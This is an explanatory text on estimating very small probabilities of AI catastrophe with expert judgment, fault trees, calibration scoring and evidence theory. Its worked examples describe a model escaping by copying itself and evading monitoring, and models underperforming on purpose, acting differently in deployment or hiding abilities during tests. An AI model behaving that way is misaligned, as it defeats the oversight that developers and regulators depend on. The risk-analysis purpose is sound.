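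All these methods require someone to define the failure first. Dorman and colleagues searched for hard-to-read stories and found some in which the model repeated "ru" dozens of times, as in a character named "Trurururu". The model gave some of these stories a high overall probability, although no person would write them. A search for violent stories would probably have missed them. Similarly, a developer who measures the rate of dangerous chemical instructions learns nothing about types of failure that nobody has thought to look for. Defining a failure is also harder when it consists of a long series of actions, each harmless by itself.

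A measured rate also applies only to the inputs that the developer sampled. If users asked about 2/7 ten times as often as Kim and colleagues did, the error rate on the juggling problem would rise about eightfold, with no change to the model. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but point out that real attackers adjust their queries to the model. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the question. Once an attacker has found a wording that works 28 percent of the time, three tries give a 63 percent chance of success, however low the rate was for the original wording.

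The choice of inputs would matter even more if a model could recognize tests, because it could then fail only in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating failure rates over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment, so that even a failure that occurs only there would have some small probability. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model.

Finally, the probability of a catastrophe also depends on how often a bad output leads to one, so even a perfect measurement of the rate of bad outputs isn't enough to estimate it. If a model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in 2,700. If the chance is one in a trillion, the yearly risk is about 1 in 2.7 million. More test runs can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because what happens after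 a dangerous answer depends on people and safeguards outside the model.

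## Asking experts for something other than a tiny number

A developer who has measured how often a model gives dangerous answers still needs someone to judge how likely those answers are to cause a catastrophe. Instead of giving a tiny probability, experts can estimate larger probabilities for someone else to multiply, compare one risk with another, state their confidence in a modest claim, or say how much they don't know. Each approach moves the difficult judgment to another part of the argument.

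### Multiplying larger probabilities

The most common approach is to break the path to disaster into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers, much as reactor engineers do with fault trees. A developer could use this method to estimate how likely one of its models is to escape and cause a catastrophe within a year.

| Step | Probability if all earlier steps have happened |
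|---|---|
| The model tries to copy itself to outside computers | 10% |
| The company's monitoring misses the attempt | 5% |
| The copy gets enough money and computing power to keep running | 2% |
| Nobody stops it before it causes a catastrophe | 1% |

The overall probability is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, although no expert had to give a probability below 1 percent.

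Errors in the answers multiply too. If all four answers are too low by a factor of three, their product is too low by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If each answer is independently as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is about a factor of nine. If one optimistic expert answers all four questions, the errors probably won't cancel.

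Dependence between the steps can cause a larger error. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is far more capable than its tests showed, and that each step would then have a 50 percent chance of happening. The table compares the probability a careful expert should give each step alone with the probability the expert should give it if the earlier steps have happened.

| | Attempt | Missed | Keeps running | Not stopped | Product |
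|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step judged alone | 10.4% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2 in a million |
| Each step judged given the earlier ones | 10.4% | 7.2% | 18% | 46% | 1 in 1,600 |

An escape that gets past the monitoring is evidence that the model is unusually capable, which makes the later steps much more likely. An expert who overlooks this will underestimate the overall probability by a factor of about 300, even if each separate answer is right.

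Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that tests may underestimate a model's abilities because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose. Every risk estimate that relies on those tests would then be too low. They expect the probability of such an underestimate to matter more than any other number in the calculation.

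Their paper describes the method behind the ransomware study in which a language model played five experts. Their classifications of cyberattacks give 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, so they first select a few. They estimate the risk of each without AI, using past incidents where possible, and then ask experts how an AI that can solve certain benchmark tasks would change it. Finally, they repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges and calculate the risk each time, which gives a spread of results.

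Each of these calculations uses values from a single expert, which can make a large difference to the result. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 10 percent chance. Averaging their answers at each step gives 5.5 percent, and multiplying the four averages gives about 9 in a million. Multiplying each expert's own answers first and then averaging the two products gives 50 in a million.

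Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and cybersecurity has many past incidents to compare estimates against, while nobody has similar experience of models escaping.

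Adding more steps makes each question easier but also makes it more likely that something is left out. An expert asked whether a government's hackers will break into a network can draw on experience of many routes, including some the analyst would not have listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and try not to split steps too finely. For simplicity, they also set the probability of success by an unlisted route to zero. In the escaping-model example, an unlisted route with a probability of one in 100,000 would raise the total from 1 to 11 in a million. To include it, someone would have to estimate that tiny probability directly.

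Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihoods in coarse bands and also break scenarios into steps. When their assessors disagree, they examine one another's reasons and choose the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. If that estimate is three times the middle one at each of four steps, multiplying the steps gives a probability 81 times as high as the middle estimates would give. Choosing high estimates is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, but the resulting probability is a poor basis for deciding how much a safety measure is worth.

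The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Murray and Wisakanto, report on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that there is no agreement on what the state of the art is. They list getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an unsolved problem. Breaking a risk into steps increases the number of estimates needed.

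### Testing the experts first

An organizer can at least find out which experts give good estimates. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed what became the "classical model" for doing this, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the organizer does or soon will. For each quantity, they give a middle value and a range they think is 90 percent likely to contain the true value. If an expert's ranges are well calibrated, the true value should fall below them 5 percent of the time and above them 5 percent of the time.

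If an expert answers ten such questions, about one true value should fall outside the range. A perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more outside with a probability of 7 percent, four or more with a probability of 1 percent, and five or more with a probability of 0.2 percent. The full score also uses the middle values. It sorts the true values into four groups and compares the share s in each group with the expected share p:

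I = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05).

I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of I at least this large by chance. The organizer multiplies this by a score for narrow ranges and uses the result to weight the expert's answers to the real questions. Accuracy scores usually differ between experts by several orders of magnitude, while scores for narrow ranges differ by only a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

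Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels that used the method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of them. But it points out that the comparison used the same scoring formula and questions that had set the weights. This is like choosing the best students with an exam and then checking the choice with the same exam. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say that equal weights often do well for producing a single best estimate, and that performance weights do better for measuring uncertainty.

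The method tests ordinary uncertainty much better than extreme confidence. In the formula in Aspinall (2013), *expert elicitation procedure*, the outermost groups each cover 5 percent of the probability, so a true value just above an expert's range counts the same as one a million times higher. The score for narrow ranges also doesn't depend on what lies beyond them.

An organizer could ask for more extreme values, such as a failure rate that the expert thinks has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded. Testing such answers would take thousands of questions, but panels have used between 5 and 55. If the true values exceeded an expert's "1 in 1,000" limits 1 time in 100, the expert would still have a 58 percent chance of a perfect record on 55 independent questions.

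An expert's estimate of a tiny quantity is easier to test than a claim to have only a tiny chance of being wrong. An expert might estimate an AI model's failure rate at one in a million, with a 90 percent range from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. Cooke's classical model can score that range once somebody has measured the rate. Developers could create good calibration questions by asking experts to predict failure rates just before measuring them. But questions about the same AI model might share a source of error, which would make an expert's record less informative than the number of questions suggests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependent questions.

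Even with good questions, the organizer has to assume that experts who do well on them will also do well on the questions of real interest. Hanea and Nane advise asking both sets of questions in exactly the same format, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. This is a serious concern for anyone multiplying probabilities, because dependence between the steps can change the answer by a factor of hundreds.

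They also report that some experts judging very small percentages give 0 percent as the bottom of their range, which the mathematics doesn't allow if the quantity can't be negative. If further explanation doesn't help, analysts usually add a very small number, such as 10⁻⁸. A later reader could mistake that number for the expert's opinion, although the analyst chose it to make the software work.

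Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject for expert judgment, because researchers could measure it in principle and have related measurements from animals. The behaviour of a god is unsuitable because there are no relevant measurements. The rate at which a chatbot gives harmful advice is close to the toxicity example. The probability of human extinction from AI seems to fall between toxicity and the behaviour of a god, since there are measurements of what models can do but none of the final steps to extinction.

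### Which risk is larger?

Experts can also compare risks without giving numbers. An expert who can't say whether a risk is one in a million may still know that it is larger than another risk, and that may be all a company needs to decide what to fix first. Murray and colleagues use comparisons to rank benchmark tasks by difficulty. A language model ranks the tasks in three ways, by scoring each one separately, by repeatedly picking the easiest one left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They combine the rankings by giving each task points for its position in each one. The result agreed well with experts' rankings. But judging a task's difficulty from its description is much easier than judging a catastrophe's probability that way.

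An organizer can check comparisons for contradictions. If an expert says that risk A is larger than B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A, at least one answer is wrong. With three risks, someone answering at random would avoid a contradiction three times out of four. With five risks there are ten pairs to compare, and random answers would avoid a contradiction only 12 percent of the time. Passing this test shows that the expert's ranking is consistent, but the ranking can still be wrong, as it was for the students who consistently ranked botulism above lightning, most of whom would have passed.

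Comparing an unknown risk with a known one can also give a rough number. The probability of tossing ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the probability of tossing twenty is about one in a million. An expert who considers a catastrophe less likely than ten heads but more likely than twenty has given a range whose ends differ by a factor of about 1,000. Measured failure rates can serve as references too. Suppose a developer finds that its model leaks private data in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and experts agree that it gives usable weapons instructions less often. Their judgment gives the developer an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for weapons instructions, but it can't show whether the true rate is 1 in 20,000 or one in a billion.

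The expert still needs some sense of how likely the unknown event is. The organizer's choice of references can also influence the answer, as the examples of rare events may have done in the public survey about extinction.

A ranking also can't show whether even the largest risk is worth spending money on. Rowe and Beard discuss a version that ranks catastrophes only by their worst outcome, which removes the need for probabilities. But this version would rank a very likely disaster and an almost impossible one as equally urgent if they were equally bad, and all causes of human extinction would tie for first place.

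### One modest claim and the worst case behind it

Sometimes an expert can justify one statement about a failure rate but has no further opinion. For example, an engineer might be 99 percent confident that a shutdown system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues extend their worst-case bound for such statements to include test results. This method is now known as conservative Bayesian inference.

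Let y be the claimed limit, here 1 in 2,000, and x the doubt, here 1 percent. The method puts 99 percent of the probability on a failure rate of exactly y, the highest rate the claim allows. It puts the other 1 percent on some higher rate z. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure on the next demand as

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx].

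The analyst then chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. Before any tests, that z is 1, which gives the original bound. Each successful test lowers the bound.

| Demands without a failure | Highest probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 332 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,174 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,745 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,984 |

After 50 successes, the worst-case failure rate, z, is about 1 in 50. A system that fails this often has a 36 percent chance of passing 50 demands, so the test has not ruled it out. A much less reliable system would probably have failed already, and a more reliable one would add less to the risk. Engineers can use the resulting limit as a single number in the calculation for a whole plant. The limit will err on the safe side if the expert's confidence was justified and the tests represented real use.

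The limit never falls below 1 in 2,000, however long the system works, because the method assumes that the failure rate is no lower than the expert claimed. It can fall further if the expert also sees a chance that the system has no faults. If that chance is 50 percent, 1,000 successes bring the limit to about 1 in 5,300. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple design is perfect than judging that a flawed one will almost never fail. Asking about perfection could help with a simple switch that cuts a model's power, but an expert seems very unlikely to give a large language model a 50 percent chance of being perfect.

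For one-in-a-million claims, the method greatly reduces the testing needed, but nearly all of the reduction comes from the expert's confidence. If an expert is 99 percent confident that a failure rate is at most one in a million, about 3,700 demands without a failure bring the limit down to two in a million. Testing alone would need 1.5 million by the rule of three. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 demands would have a 69 percent chance of passing the same test. If the expert's confidence should have been 90 percent, the limit after 3,700 demands would be about 12 in a million.

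The method is therefore most useful when the claim is modest and somebody can run the system many times. A developer could use it for a filter or a shutdown procedure, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Saying how much is unknown

An expert with no good basis for a probability could also say so. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), the CSET brief that introduced the half-seen die, proposes two measures from evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. For the die, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6, which are the lowest and highest possible probabilities of rolling a star.

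Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. To convert the three numbers into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N).

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
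| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent may therefore mean very different things. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is down to chance. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence either way. A government might fund research in response to the second expert, but research would be pointless if the first expert were right that nothing remained to be learned.

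The same applies to an estimate of one in a million. It could come from an expert who is 99.9999 percent certain there will be no catastrophe, or from one with the triplet [0.000000001, 0.000999999, 0.999], who considers a catastrophe 99.9 percent plausible. Asking experts for their triplets would distinguish the two.

Asking for triplets might also show where people disagree. Lohn uses the forecasting study in which a worried group put the risk at 25 percent and sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets.

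Experts would have to supply the triplet by judgment too, and there is no reason to expect them to be better at this than at judging probabilities. Lohn accepts this and adds that the new measures may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Experts could also still give extreme numbers, such as a Plausibility of one in a million for a catastrophe.

Converting a triplet into a probability also requires choosing how to treat the ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves it out, but an analyst could split it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. For the expert with 99.9 percent ignorance, the probability would then be about 50 percent instead of one in a million.

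The rule for combining experts matters as well. Dempster's rule, one of the two that Lohn explains, multiplies the experts' certainties and rescales the result to remove contradictions. Suppose two experts each give a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance and claim no ignorance. The combined figure is

(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.001 × 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.999) ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, although neither expert gave a number anywhere near that small. The result makes sense if each expert has separate evidence against the catastrophe. If they have read the same papers, it counts the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends a different method for experts who share evidence, and it would leave the figure at 1 in 1,000. The analyst still has to judge how much evidence they share.

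The other rule, Yager's, treats contradictions between experts as ignorance. Lohn considers one expert who is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20 percent certain. If both assign the remainder to certainty that it won't happen, the combined Belief is 3 percent by Yager's rule and 4.2 percent by Dempster's. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, both rules give 32 percent. An analyst who has only the 15 and 20 percent figures can't tell which result is right, and Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming.

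A Bayesian would add that someone eventually has to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would certainly prevent a $1 billion disaster. It is worth buying if the disaster's probability is above 10 percent. If the disaster has a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent, the safeguard is worth buying judged by Plausibility but not by Belief. The buyer needs either a probability or a rule, such as always acting on Plausibility. A rule that uses a weighted average of the two works much like a probability. In this example, the buyer would pay for the safeguard if the weight on Plausibility were above about 10 percent.

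Rowe and Beard discuss a similar problem with ranges: policymakers might conclude from a wide one that nobody knows enough to act. One study put the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001 and 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Rowe and Beard think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention. That is a reasonable rule for deciding what to study, but acting on the upper end of every range would soon use up any budget.

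Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of these measures, agrees that they offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Describing evidence seems to be their best use. An expert can report a triplet to show what evidence a probability is based on, and whoever makes the decision can then state how they dealt with the ignorance.

### Margins and fixed limits

Engineers can sometimes avoid asking how likely a danger is by preparing for it anyway, as reactor designers do for a break in the largest pipe. They also add safety margins. If a crane's heaviest expected load is two tonnes, they might give it a cable that can hold ten. They then don't have to estimate the probability of a three-tonne load, though they still have to decide that ten tonnes is enough.

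That decision is easier for a cable because engineers can measure load and strength in the same unit. A developer might set a similar margin by adding safeguards when a model can do 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, instead of waiting until it can do 50 percent. But a model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards against them have no common unit. The margin could be generous or far too small, and developers can tell which only from experience or expert judgment.

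British regulators faced this problem when they accepted a weaker claim for the shutdown software at Sizewell B, that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, it was never clear how confident the regulators were in that claim or how confident they needed to be. After the reactor was licensed, engineers tested the software extensively under realistic conditions. The results supported the claim with high confidence, so the regulators' earlier judgment was sound on that point.

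A later British study group discussed formally requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims, but regulators had not adopted this requirement by 2011. The nuclear regulator's revised principles did require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software. Such a team can find out whether a safeguard works without estimating how likely anyone is to need it.

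Governments can also set limits that don't depend on the probability of a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues compare proposed "red lines" for AI with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as unacceptable however small the risk of a particular use. A government could, for example, forbid companies from releasing any model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. Officials would still have to judge which abilities are dangerous enough to ban, and how much testing is enough to show that a model lacks them. If a model hides the ability during tests, the company could break the rule without knowing it.
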